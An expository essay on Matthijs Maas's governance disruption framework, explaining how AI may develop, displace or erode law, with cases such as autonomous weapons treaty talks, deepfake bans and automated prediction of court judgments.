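# Matthijs Maas's governance disruption framework: how AI changes law, and how legal scholars can study it

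## What the framework asks and how it developed

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar and senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses the term "governance disruption" for the ways artificial intelligence changes the rules, procedures and political foundations of the law that ought to govern it. Most writing on AI and law is instead about how law should regulate AI, such as who pays when a driverless car hits someone or whether states should ban a weapon.

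Maas's framework sorts the ways AI can change law into three kinds. Development means that legislators, judges or treaty parties change rules or concepts to cope with AI, but keep the basic form and aims of the law. Displacement means that AI systems do work that lawyers and officials used to do, or control behaviour directly without any legal rule. Destruction means that attempts to adapt the law fail and particular rules lose their force, or that AI weakens the authority of law more generally.

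Maas began with international law, where the question is hardest to put off. Unlike a state, the world has no parliament to pass statutes and no police to enforce them. States make international law mainly through treaties, which bind the states that join them, and custom, the general practice that states follow because they regard it as obligatory. International courts interpret both.

In the lecture slides *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Maas (2024) reviews the parts of international law that might govern AI, none of which adapts quickly. Custom is broad and does not depend on any particular technology, but it is vague, and states dispute how it applies to AI. Treaties create firmer duties, but mostly within a single domain such as road traffic or data protection. Courts wait for a case and then take years to decide it. Judges and states can extend an old rule by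 analogy, but only within limits. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 forbid bombardment from balloons, for example, and Maas doubts that anyone would accept that they also outlaw weapons platforms in orbit. New institutions also take time to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, but states did not significantly strengthen its verification powers until 1997.

### The 2019 article and its verdict

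Maas first published the three categories in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), an article in the *Melbourne Journal of International Law*, a few months after giving a talk of the same title at a Cambridge conference. The article begins with the long history of new technology driving, shaping and sometimes destroying international law. Technology does this directly when it creates new entities or makes new behaviour possible, and indirectly when it changes what states want or what they gain by cooperating. Maas's shorthand for the three categories is patching, substitution and erosion.

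Maas thinks that international law could in principle absorb many of the challenges of AI through development. He considers displacement unlikely, because although AI may help check whether states comply, the prospects of an "automated international law" look "slim". He sees destruction as the real danger in practice, because the gaps that AI opens will be hard to patch and because AI offers strategic capabilities that give powerful states less reason to participate fully in a legal regime or obey it. Some regimes therefore risk becoming obsolete.

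The pessimism is therefore at least as much about politics as about law. Even if lawyers can draft a suitable rule for a new technology, the states with the most to lose from that rule may refuse to sign it. Maas drew this conclusion from earlier technologies and legal scholarship, so it is a forecast about AI rather than a finding.

### A general model of legal disruption

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020) widened the framework from international law to legal systems in general. Hin-Yan Liu, who coordinated a research group on the subject at the University of Copenhagen, wrote it with Maas, a doctoral fellow there, and John Danaher, Luisa Scarcella, Michaela Lexer and Léonard Van Rompaey. They credit the three categories to Maas's 2019 article, and jointly added an account of what happens before any legal response, which they call the disruptive moment. Other parts come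 from outside the group, including the list of legal problems that call for development, which Maas had adapted from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses.

Liu and colleagues think that without a general model, lawmakers deal with each problem only as it appears. Their main example is the deepfake, a realistic fake image or video made with AI. The technique emerged in 2017. Virginia banned its use for non-consensual pornography in the summer of 2019, and bans in California and China followed that autumn. Each law dealt with a visible misuse. Technical fixes did no better. Early detectors looked for faces that did not blink, but within months deepfakes showed faces blinking. The deeper harm may be that the public stops trusting any recording and politicians can dismiss a genuine one as fake, which a ban on one kind of video does little to address.

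Lawyers discuss autonomous weapons under the laws of war and autonomous cars under the highway code, but both raise the question of who is responsible for harm when no human made the decision.

Sceptics argue that existing law has absorbed new technologies before and will absorb AI too. Liu and colleagues accept that law often adapts bit by bit, but they worry that lawyers who study one application at a time miss AI's indirect effects. This worry is reasonable but hard to test, because effects diffuse enough to escape notice are also difficult to measure.

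### Two older arguments about technology and law

Lawyers had already debated whether a technology deserves its own field of legal study. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of "cyberlaw" by comparing it to "the law of the horse", a course that would collect every case involving a horse. He argued that students would do better to learn general legal rules and apply them to horses, or to the internet, as needed.

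Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, answered in 1999. He agreed that a subject belongs in law school only if it illuminates the entire law, but thought cyberspace passed this test because it exposes the limits of law as a regulator. In his scheme, four forces constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. For example, a website that requires a password controls who can enter without relying on a statute.

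Liu and colleagues want to use AI to examine what the law assumes, as Lessig did with the internet. Lawyers learn to close gaps quickly and restore the old balance. This gives people certainty, but it also means missing a rare chance to see those assumptions. For instance, rules on responsibility assume a division between agents who act and objects that they use, but some AI systems seem to fall between the two.

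The second argument is about where legal analysis of a technology should begin. In 2015 Ryan Calo, who studies robots and the law, proposed starting from the technology's essential qualities. For robots he named three: embodiment (they can cause physical harm), emergence (they behave in ways their programming does not fully dictate) and social valence (people respond to them as something between a thing and a person). A lawyer can use such qualities to work out which legal problems to expect, and whether the technology is exceptional enough to need systematic legal change.

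Jack Balkin, another legal scholar, objected that the problems depend on how people use a technology and on how it changes their dealings with one another. He suggested asking which features of social life the technology makes salient. His best evidence is the internet, because a list of its essential features would have depended on the year it was written. A scholar in 1991 might have included anonymity. By 1999 it was clear that states could control much online traffic, and lawyers worried about filtering and surveillance. By 2008 the striking feature was how easily people could organise.

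Liu and colleagues mostly agree with Balkin, and add a case from the law of the sea that the scholar Rebecca Crootof has studied. Early treaties on naval warfare required a warship to warn civilian vessels before firing and to rescue survivors. The drafters assumed that warships sail on the surface and have room on board. Neither assumption held for submarines, and the rules became what Crootof calls "jurisprudential space junk".

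However, they have two criticisms of Balkin's approach. The first is that the term "salience" suggests a technology only reveals existing problems, when it can also create new ones. The second is that salience gives no way to rank problems by severity. Their own model only partly solves the second problem. Under it, AI is legally disruptive only where it displaces core legal presumptions, subverts legal principles or systematically distorts how the legal system works. This sets a minimum threshold but doesn't rank the problems that meet it.

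### The disruptive moment

A disruptive moment occurs when people in a legal system see that a new technology has created a problem that existing law does not handle. To explain how this happens, Liu and colleagues borrow the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that a technology gives to someone able to use it. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term for what an environment offers an animal, whether or not the animal notices. Don Norman, who writes on design, applied it to manufactured objects and stressed perception, because a function that no user notices is of little use to a designer. Lawyers have more reason to worry about unnoticed functions, since someone may suddenly discover them.

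The authors adapt a scheme from the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu in which three obstacles can keep an affordance out of use. Each obstacle can disappear separately and cause its own disruptive moment.

The first obstacle is that the necessary technology does not exist yet. Various governments had long wanted to watch and steer whole populations, but lacked the technology to do it until cheap sensors, large data sets and AI analysis became available. In such cases the technology is directly linked to the legal problem, so lawyers can forecast a fair amount from what the new system can do.

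People may also not have noticed what a technology allows. An AI model can have a security weakness for years before somebody finds the input that fools it. Noticing a possible use can disrupt law even if nobody has deployed the technology. Autonomous weapons, for example, raised questions about control and responsibility once people realised that armies might use them.

The last obstacle is reluctance, when people know they could do something but hold back for moral or practical reasons. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States connect AI to its nuclear forces, because faster attacks leave leaders less time to decide. Liu and colleagues treat this as a use that people had invented and noticed but not yet exploited. They would expect new legal problems if a government went ahead, perhaps different from those scholars had discussed beforehand.

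This explains why one technology can cause several moments years apart. After the invention, the timing depends on when people discover a use and lose their inhibitions about it, neither of which requires a new device. Lawyers may then face a sudden problem that no recent breakthrough explains, and fail to connect it with an earlier problem caused by the same technology. The timing can also differ between countries.

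The authors present the obstacles as a sequence, but their own examples do not always follow it. In the 1970s, scholars saw a use for weather control and proposed international rules for it before anyone could invent the means, and the technology never arrived in the form they imagined. The scheme works better as a list of separate barriers than as a sequence. The authors acknowledge that "moment" is also a simplification. With nuclear weapons, people may have realised all at once that the old order no longer fitted, whereas other technologies unsettle the law gradually, until the accumulated strain becomes obvious.

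Disruption can also start outside or inside the legal system. It is extrinsic when people adopt a technology for their own reasons and the law has to react. For example, people don't build autonomous cars mainly to improve compliance with the highway code, but the code must change to deal with them. Disruption is intrinsic when the legal system adopts the technology. Police forces may adopt facial recognition to enforce the criminal law better, and later find that it has changed how people behave and undermined other legal norms. Displacement often begins with intrinsic disruption, while destruction usually begins with an outside shock.

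One technology can set off all three responses at once. Drones, for example, create a need for new rules on liability, privacy and no-fly zones (development). They also strengthen police surveillance (displacement) and help gangs smuggle drugs past the usual controls (destruction). The framework leaves open whether such effects amplify one another or cancel out.

### One lens among three

Maas submitted his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, at the University of Copenhagen in September 2020 and presented it in April 2021. In it, he returned to the international level and asked how to design lasting institutions for AI "using governance systems that may themselves be left changed". Governance disruption became one of his three lenses for answering this question.

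The sociotechnical change lens concerns how a technology changes what people do and how they relate to one another. AI systems and their uses keep changing, which puts constant pressure on earlier treaties and institutions and makes it unclear when a new one is necessary. The governance disruption lens covers the legal tools themselves, including the use of AI to support or contest the making, monitoring and enforcement of treaties. The third lens, regime complexity, covers the many overlapping treaties, institutions and forums that govern one subject with no single authority above them, and how they affect which new agreements are feasible.

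Autonomous weapons show how the lenses differ. A researcher using the first lens would study how the weapons change the conduct of war. One using the second would ask whether the legal distinction between a weapon and its user still holds. One using the third would examine the forums where states discuss the weapons, since they have done so for years under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons that they wrote for other purposes.

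*AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) appeared between the dissertation and the book. Maas had called the prospects of displacement slim in 2019, but in this paper he examined displacement at length and considered how even modest automation might repair the fragmentation of international law or speed it up.

The fullest version is Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025 and which is free to read. Maas rewrote the dissertation for the book and gave each lens a chapter, with governance disruption in chapter 5. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) describes that chapter as covering damage to the substance of law, to the processes for making and applying it, and to the political foundations that give it legitimacy.

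The lenses overlap a little. Under sociotechnical change, Maas distinguishes six types of problem that AI can pose, such as security threats and physical safety risks, and governance disruption is one of them. A researcher can therefore study it both as a harm that may justify regulation and as a reason the regulation may not work. In the blog post *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas writes that many of the book's lessons apply to domestic legal systems as well as to relations between states, including those on when to regulate AI and how to keep the rules flexible.

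## How law adapts to AI, and how it fails to

Erosion, in which a particular rule loses its force, begins where the law needed to develop and failed to, so erosion and development start from the same problems. Maas lists four such problems, adapted from Lyria Bennett Moses. A technology may allow conduct that no rule covers, make it unclear how a rule applies, leave a rule covering too much or too little, or make a rule obsolete.

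### Gaps, doubts and rules of the wrong scope

Nuclear-armed states keep some missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that an enemy who strikes first cannot destroy them all. As an example of a new gap, Liu and colleagues consider AI systems that could analyse enough data to track these hidden forces. Such a system would weaken deterrence, but because it is not a weapon, it fits poorly into treaties that limit missiles and warheads. Liu and colleagues think it might need a treaty or institution of its own. They treat whether rival nuclear powers would ever agree to one as a separate question.

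Uncertainty arises when a rule exists but nobody is sure whether it applies to a new technology. The technology may fit no legal category, fit two categories with conflicting rules, or blur a category that used to be clear. AI blurs the line between agents and objects and, in the laws of war, the line between weapons and their users. This leaves it unclear who should answer for harm that an AI system's maker could not predict.

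A legislature or court can settle such doubts by deciding. But courts often decide by analogy, and a judge who likens an AI system to an employee will arrive at different liability rules from one who likens it to a dog or a toaster. Maas's book discusses the pitfalls of using analogies to speed up legal adaptation.

The third problem is wrong scope. Shawn Bayern and other legal scholars have argued that US company law lets someone set up a limited liability company whose operating agreement puts an AI system in control. Since a company is a legal person, the AI system would in effect acquire legal personality through a loophole. Thomas Burri, who writes on international law and AI, has argued that if someone founded such a company in the European Union, the principle of mutual recognition would force every other member state to recognise it. Matthew Scherer, a scholar of AI regulation, is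 among those who doubt that courts would accept the manoeuvre.

Rules can also cover too little, or forbid something harmless because the drafters never imagined it. *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman's (2026) review essay on Maas's book, gives the examples of maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and laws in many countries that make it an offence to leave a car unattended. Legislators can fix both with a short amendment. Chesterman also warns against drafting too broadly. Under a literal reading of the 1980s US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse.

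### How a rule becomes obsolete

A rule becomes obsolete most simply when the conduct it regulates disappears. Laws on telegraphs are the standard example. If AI-controlled machines replaced most soldiers, the rules on how to treat prisoners of war might become obsolete too. Liu and colleagues think this is fairly rare, because new technology adds kinds of behaviour more often than it removes them. It is also mostly harmless, although an obsolete statute can still mislead a judge who reasons from it.

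A rule faces a more serious problem when people still do what it regulates but the assumption that justified it no longer holds. Liu and colleagues argue, for example, that the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights assumes that societies will continue to need, and be able to employ, much of their population. If AI left many people permanently unemployable, the right could lose its function, and much of what the International Labour Organization has built on it would need rethinking. This argument depends on a forecast about jobs, and even if the forecast is right, one could equally argue that a right to work matters most when work is scarce.

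According to Maas, the US government revised its threshold for a "supercomputer" six times in under a decade. The figure rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. The rule stayed useful because one government could change the number by itself. Changing the same threshold in a treaty would have required the consent of its parties, or a body with the power to update it.

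Drafters can try to avoid the problem by not mentioning any particular technology. Rayón-Viña points out that such general wording lasts longer but may be too broad to work well. More precise wording helps officials apply the law consistently, but it becomes outdated sooner.

Finally, a technology can make a rule too expensive to enforce. One response is to restrict the technology. In 2019, the New York police demanded that Google stop its navigation app Waze from showing drivers where drink-driving checkpoints were. Another response is to steer the technology's design. When digital telephone networks made wiretapping harder, the US government required telephone companies to choose network designs that allowed it. Liu and colleagues expect the second response to be more common with AI, because it is hard to ban a technique with thousands of legitimate uses just to prevent one bad use.

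### When lawmakers do nothing, or act piecemeal

None of these repairs is guaranteed. Lawmakers may leave the law alone because of neglect, lobbying or deadlock, and sometimes leaving it alone is right. Bennett Moses observed that traffic laws still apply to cars with electric windows, and that nobody writes articles calling for clarification. Many technologies that lawyers first treated as revolutionary also turned out to need little or no legal change. But when the law does need repair and doesn't get it, Liu and colleagues expect the strain between law and practice to grow until it causes another disruptive moment or the rule loses its force.

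This prediction is informative only if researchers specify beforehand what would count as a genuine disruption. Otherwise, when the law stays the same, they can wait to see whether trouble follows and then classify the disruption as genuine or not to fit the prediction.

Acting can also cause problems. If lawyers who work on cars, weapons and medical devices each settle differently who is responsible for an autonomous system, the law as a whole becomes less coherent, and the next technology that cuts across those fields will face incompatible rules. Liu and colleagues think this makes displacement or destruction more likely the next time. They also warn of a boomerang effect, in which courts that have to decide what responsibility means for an AI system may unsettle what it means for human beings.

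Piecemeal reform could plausibly weaken a legal system, but the 2020 article gives no case in which it demonstrably did. The claim is also in some tension with Maas's later book. By Rayón-Viña's account, the book defends a plurality of overlapping institutions, arguing that they adapt to AI more flexibly than a single central body could. Experiments in separate fields of law are useful if someone later compares the results and makes the rules consistent again, but the 2020 article's main concern is that nobody will do this.

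### Whether existing law is enough

Some scholars think much less needs to change. Liu and colleagues cite Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Robotization* (2019) for the view that existing regimes may well accommodate many of the challenges AI creates. The chapter surveys the international law that governs uses of AI and robotics affecting global security. Most earlier writing on that subject had dealt only with autonomous weapons.

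A bank that uses AI to decide on loans is still subject to banking and discrimination law. Chesterman makes the general point that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall within traditional jurisdictions, whereas space travel and the early internet opened up new territory. He credits Maas with not overstating the case in the book, which suggests a more moderate position than the 2019 verdict that AI would be destructive to key areas of international law. Chesterman thinks states can uphold safety requirements and norms against bias by ensuring that existing product liability and human rights law applies. He would reserve new rules for structural problems. He wants red lines against AI that humans cannot control or contain, and transparency rules that keep every AI system's actions attributable to a person, company or state.

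Liu and colleagues concede that, in principle, a legal system with complete freedom to redefine its categories could deal with almost any problem that people can describe in ordinary language. It could, for instance, create a third category between agent and object and write rules for it. But they reply that lawmakers never have that freedom. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether those in charge of the law will manage to make the changes, and a survey of applicable treaties cannot settle that.

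A sceptic might object that if only politics stands in the way, AI has not disrupted the law. Liu and colleagues accept that the cause may be political, but argue that the law still suffers, because people lose respect for legal instruments that visibly fail to deal with a problem. This is reasonable, but states fail to agree on many subjects that involve no new technology. To attribute legal erosion to AI, a researcher has to show that something about the technology made agreement harder.

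### What blocks adaptation

Part of the difficulty is conceptual. Precedent, metaphors from earlier cases, and what the public will recognise as sensible all limit which reforms lawmakers consider.

The political obstacles are probably more serious. Those who gain most from a technology have little reason to accept limits, as Maas stressed in 2019. The technology may also fall along an existing political divide, or spread too easily for anyone to contain. Its future may be too unclear for regulators to know what to regulate. This last problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology to control it easily.

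Scherer argued in 2016 that AI development is especially hard to regulate because it is discreet (it needs little visible infrastructure), diffuse (developers work in scattered places), discrete (they build components separately) and opaque (outsiders can't easily inspect the systems). Opacity remains a problem, but frontier development now looks less diffuse. Chesterman describes an industry in which a small number of companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Governments can find these companies more easily than scattered hobbyists, though the companies may be powerful enough to resist regulation.

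Cyberweapons are Liu and colleagues' main example of a problem that states recognise but cannot resolve. Scholars of military law distinguish "regulation-tolerant" from "regulation-resistant" weapons, and cyberweapons appear to be the resistant kind. Unlike missile silos, which inspectors can count, malicious code has no clear physical signature, and it is hard to tell who launched an attack or whether a state is complying with an agreement. In a doctoral dissertation on cyber arms control, Thomas Reinhold likewise finds that many established measures do not work in cyberspace for technical reasons, and that even the concept of a weapon becomes less clear there.

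Sayapin's *International Law for a Fragile World* describes the NotPetya malware, which attackers first directed at Ukrainian infrastructure in 2017. It spread around the world and did billions of dollars of damage to shipping, pharmaceutical and other companies. Investigators may need months to trace such an attack, and governments may still disagree about who was responsible.

Sayapin nevertheless notes wide acceptance that the rules on sovereignty, non-intervention and the use of force apply in cyberspace, though states disagree about how to apply them and some find the ambiguity useful. Arms control may also become more feasible there. Reinhold looks for technical measures of transparency and verification, and if any of them worked, one of the main obstacles would shrink. The example shows that one kind of software can frustrate arms control, but not that AI has done so. It is relevant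 to AI only to the extent that military AI is equally hard to see and count.

Erosion can also happen gradually within one country. Liu and colleagues credit the legal scholar Roger Brownsword with a scenario that resembles the American prohibition of alcohol. A frightening incident leads regulators to ban a technology. The ban proves unpopular and many people ignore it, so regulators allow restricted access instead. They then relax the restrictions until the law permits whatever people would have done without it. Each step looks like development because a legislature has amended a statute, but the process is erosion because the law no longer serves its original aim. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish erosion from development by counting amendments.

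### Autonomous weapons as a test

Autonomous weapons are a good test of this distinction because states have argued about them for so long. Chesterman dates the first efforts to around 2009, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control was founded. A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013, and states later discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. Liu and colleagues thought in 2020 that even fully autonomous weapons could plausibly fit this structure. States had already used it to ban blinding lasers before armies adopted them. But blinding lasers are a narrow class of weapon, whereas armies can add autonomy to almost any weapon they have.

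The convention's expert group made some progress in 2023. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *International governance of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space* reports that the group adopted language that could be the basis of two-tiered regulation, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The parties also adopted a mandate that could mark an endpoint for the discussion. In April 2026, Sayapin described a debate that still centred on "meaningful human control". In October of that year, Chesterman called international responses to AI as a whole "overwhelmingly non-binding".

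More than a decade of talks without a treaty doesn't show whether the law is failing to adapt or just developing slowly. Chesterman observes that major changes in international institutions have usually followed a catastrophe. The taboo against chemical weapons owes much to their use in the trenches of the First World War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency owes much to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an exception.

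States' behavior in the meantime is better evidence. If their military manuals and purchasing rules converged on similar limits and they objected to a breach whoever committed it, that would point to development. If successive drafts were weakened until they allowed everything armies already do, or the talks ended with no agreement and no other forum took them over, that would point to erosion. A strong treaty that the main military powers refused to join would be harder to classify.

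States have a poor record of applying legal rules consistently. Chesterman writes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. This doesn't mean they consider such weapons acceptable in general, but states can later invoke an exception made for a good cause to defend other actions. Some international lawyers called NATO's intervention over Kosovo in 1999 "illegal but legitimate", and Russia later cited such arguments to support its annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

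Rules can also lose their force without anyone openly breaking them. Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Sayapin argues that these rules presume human judgement, and that AI systems which recommend targets leave less time for it. Officers then supervise decisions they used to make, and the state remains formally responsible but has less control over what happens. A researcher could test this by measuring how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. Sayapin argues the case well but gives no such figures, so it remains unconfirmed.

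On the evidence up to October 2026, the negotiations on autonomous weapons look more like slow development of the law than erosion, because the expert group had produced wording that states could build on. Practice is more concerning. But there was never a specific ban on these weapons, so any argument that AI has eroded the law has to rest on the older rules about civilians, and nobody has yet shown by measurement that AI has weakened those.

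### Decline

Liu and colleagues present decline, a loss of authority by law in general, as rarer and more speculative than erosion. It could result from technologies that help people evade, resist or contest the law as such. For example, printed patterns can hide a person from automated cameras, and AI may help criminals commit familiar crimes on a larger scale. But Liu and colleagues also acknowledge strong counter-evidence, which is that new technologies in many areas seem to help states disproportionately, especially with surveillance.

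Maas's 2025 book puts more weight on deliberate attack. As Rayón-Viña describes it, an actor can use AI as an "anti-law weapon" to manipulate public opinion, undermine trust in elections or systematically exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions. Decline is easier to study in this form than as a general fear of lawlessness, because an attack has an actor and a target, and it can fail.

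Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes much further. He takes the term "a-legality" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who uses it for acts that existing law cannot classify as either legal or illegal. Veitch thinks it applies to what trained, autonomous systems do, because no legal person performs the act and the threat of punishment has no effect on the system. His example is AI agents that run on blockchains and control their own money and computing power. Copying protected text to train a model is different, because the company and the copyright holders disagree about whether it is lawful but both accept that the question has an answer. As governments come to depend on autonomous AI, Veitch expects states to lose authority along with their laws, and he thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies.

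Veitch's argument that AI has escaped the law seems hasty, because law has always dealt with harm from things that nobody can punish. When a dog bites someone, the court turns to the owner. To support his claim, Veitch would need cases in which the law cannot reach any developer, owner or operator, and of his examples only the blockchain agents come close. Chesterman's proposed rule on attribution is meant to prevent such cases.

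If international law loses authority, AI may not be the main reason. In *A Moment of Peril—and Possibility—to Reimagine the International Legal Order*, a European Center for Populism Studies interview, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway says that "what makes international law work is that states believe it works". She fears that repeated unilateral uses of force could set off a "reverse norm cascade", in which states stop believing that the rules matter and stop acting as if they did. Since this could happen without AI, a researcher who wanted to blame AI would have to find a state that broke or abandoned a rule it would otherwise have kept, and show that AI gave it the means or the motive. Maas's 2021 paper suggests some places to look, since AI may benefit some states more than others, change what they value, or serve as an asymmetric weapon.

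## When AI takes over the work of law

Development and destruction mostly begin when people or states use AI in ways existing law does not handle. Displacement instead gives new powers to the legislators, courts, police forces and treaty bodies that make and enforce the law. For instance, a tax office could check every return instead of a sample. People may then obey the law more than before, so a researcher who looks only for gaps and breaches would miss the change.

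In the 2021 paper on the fragmentation of international law, Maas describes three pathways to displacement. AI could automate rule-making and the arbitration of disputes, it could automate monitoring and enforcement, or states could replace international law with technology that controls behaviour directly. In the first two, a machine does some of the work of finding or applying a legal rule, while in the third there may be no rule to apply.

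### Automating the search for rules

Customary law seems well suited to automation. To prove that a custom exists, a lawyer needs evidence of what states do and of what they believe the law requires. No court can read the records of almost 200 states, so judges work from a selection. Van den Hoven (2022), in *Making the Legal World*, relays a warning from the international lawyer Stefan Talmon that a court might collect only the practice that supports a rule it already has in mind.

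Software could read much more, and the legal scholar Tamar Megiddo thinks larger and more varied datasets would reduce this bias. Megiddo also thinks machine learning might suggest customs nobody had considered, which human researchers could then check. Van den Hoven describes some early projects of this kind. One group of scholars mapped how states reacted to the American strikes on Syria in April 2018, to work out their legal positions on the use of force. Another project measured how far states accept the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert text on how international law applies to cyber operations.

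More data does not settle which statements count as evidence of legal belief. A government may condemn an air strike because it dislikes the attacker, without meaning that the strike was unlawful, and someone has to decide how the software should classify that statement. Megiddo also accepts that smaller, poorer and non-English-speaking states would remain underrepresented, because the method takes resources they lack. Van den Hoven's main conclusion is that lawyers cannot assume that technology will guide behaviour in a way that fits with how law guides it.

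### Predicting judgments

There were similar hopes for AI in the courts. In 2016 the computer scientist Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues tested whether a program could predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They used 584 cases on torture, fair trial and private life. In half of them, the court had found that the state violated the European Convention. The program learned which words and topics went with each outcome, then classified cases it had not seen. It was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

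However, the text came from the court's own published judgments. The team had no access to the applications and briefs that parties file before a decision, and acknowledged using the judgments as a substitute. A court that knows how a case ended may describe the facts in a way that supports the result, so the program may have partly detected outcomes already reflected in the text instead of predicting them.

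Masha Medvedeva and colleagues later ran a harder test, training a program on older Strasbourg cases and trying it on newer ones. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. They also reached 65% using only the judges' surnames, so a program can evidently predict outcomes fairly well without anything a lawyer would accept as a reason.

These studies contributed to talk of "robo-judging". Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* examined the idea in 2020 through the rights to social security and a fair trial. Optimists expected cheaper legal services and more predictable decisions, while critics feared arbitrariness, inequality and new forms of social control.

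### What newer systems can do

Since then, language models have become able to write legal arguments, not just classify old cases. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a report that Maas co-wrote, that GPT-3.5 got at most a B on law school exams in 2022, whereas OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. They expected their account of legal AI to become outdated quickly, and newer models have replaced both GPT-3.5 and o3.

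AI also performs well in international law, with some odd weaknesses. Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi review the results in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025). In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial contest for law students. The scores ranged from average to superior, and a few were nearly perfect. The judges praised the organisation and clarity but found the substantive analysis lacking.

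Another experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case. GPT-4o followed precedent closely and gave little weight to a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant. Law students had decided in much the same way, but professional judges had not. Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants from a judge, and critics of judicial discretion might prefer the model's approach.

There is less evidence on negotiation and monitoring. *Large Language Models and International Law* lists uses of language models including drafting new legal instruments and negotiating positions, and summarising large datasets for courts and treaty bodies. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite work on training mediators in simulated talks, drafting treaty texts and tracking whether states meet their obligations. In most of this work, AI assists diplomats and officials, who still make the decisions.

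Maas's technical reasons for doubting automated international law, set out in *International Law Does Not Compute*, are now much weaker. Scholars once suspected that there were too few international legal texts to train a capable system. Ashley Deeks, who studies international law and technology, argued in 2020 that there were plenty, including Security Council documents, human rights judgments and the negotiating records of treaties. Later models seem to have proved Deeks right, although they may also have applied skills learned from domestic law.

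These experiments barely address the political grounds. None of them required a government to accept a machine's ruling against it, or to let a rival's software monitor its military. A model that wins a student competition has shown legal skill, but states often break international law even when they understand it.

### Replacing rules with technology

Lawrence Lessig's four forces help explain why replacement is a deeper change than automation. If a driver wants to speed, the law imposes fines, social norms bring disapproval, and the market makes fuel and insurance more expensive. The fourth force, architecture, could be a speed bump or a car that cannot exceed the limit. The driver can defy the first three forces and accept the consequences, but cannot choose to speed in such a car.

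Roger Brownsword calls this last kind of control "technological management". He imagines a golf club whose members drive their carts where they should not. The club could post a rule, install cameras to catch offenders, or buy carts that stop when they leave the permitted route. With cameras, members still know there is a rule and can choose whether to follow it. The new carts remove that choice by limiting where members can drive, rather than relying on them to follow a rule about where they ought to drive.

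Much of what courts do depends on people being able to break rules. A driver who speeds to reach a hospital can explain this to a judge, who may excuse it, and enough such cases may lead the legislature to add an exception. If the car prevents speeding, there is no offence and no trial, so judges and legislators have fewer occasions to learn that a rule is bad. Protesters also lose the option of breaking an unjust law openly. According to Liu and colleagues, Brownsword has argued that autonomous traffic, autonomous weapons and systems that profile people to prevent crime raise a common question about human dignity.

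Control by design isn't always worse than law. Few people would object to a microwave that won't run with its door open. The case for a legal rule is stronger where reasonable people disagree about the limit or where exceptions matter.

Replacing law with AI could also bypass the consent of states. A country that supplied most of the world's AI systems could build limits into them that restrict what other governments do, without needing a treaty. This is speculative, but it would change international law more than a tribunal using software to sort its files would.

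### Ten roles for AI in international law

International law is fragmented because separate treaties and bodies govern trade, war, human rights and the sea, and their rules can conflict. Maas lists ten roles that AI could play in this fragmented system.

Three of the roles concern problems that AI exposes or creates. AI may be a "canary in the coal mine" that shows where regimes need to harmonise their rules, a "tough knot", or a generator of fault lines between regimes. The question of who is responsible for autonomous weapons and cars could plausibly illustrate all three. It gives lawyers in the two fields a reason to look for a shared answer. If no answer suits both fields, the question is a tough knot, and if each field adopts its own answer, the result may be a new fault line.

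Four more roles depend on at least modest legal automation. AI could shield international law from fragmentation, or it could patch, cure or accelerate that fragmentation. Patching looks the most practical. Deeks has suggested that models could map how treaties interact, so that drafters can foresee a conflict and avoid it. Curing fragmentation would be much harder, because states sometimes deliberately create treaty conflicts to escape an obligation. Such a state could use the same map to find the most useful conflict, and AI would then accelerate fragmentation.

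In the remaining three roles, AI contributes to the contestation or erosion of the legal order by benefiting some states more than others, changing what states value, or serving as an asymmetric weapon. Data-driven custom is an example of unequal benefits. If only rich governments can afford to search the world's legal records, they will find evidence for the rules they prefer, and poorer governments will struggle to check it.

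The list is useful for generating hypotheses but not for predicting which role AI will play. The same software can repair the law or help fragment it, depending on who uses it.

### Objections to automation

Some objections to automated enforcement apply even if the software is accurate. Legislators often write rules expecting officials to enforce them leniently. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They also cite research on what would happen if regulators switched from selective enforcement of the European Union's data protection law to automated monitoring of the whole internet. Rules that officials rarely enforce could suddenly have serious effects that legislators never intended. A government that automates enforcement may therefore also need to rewrite the law.

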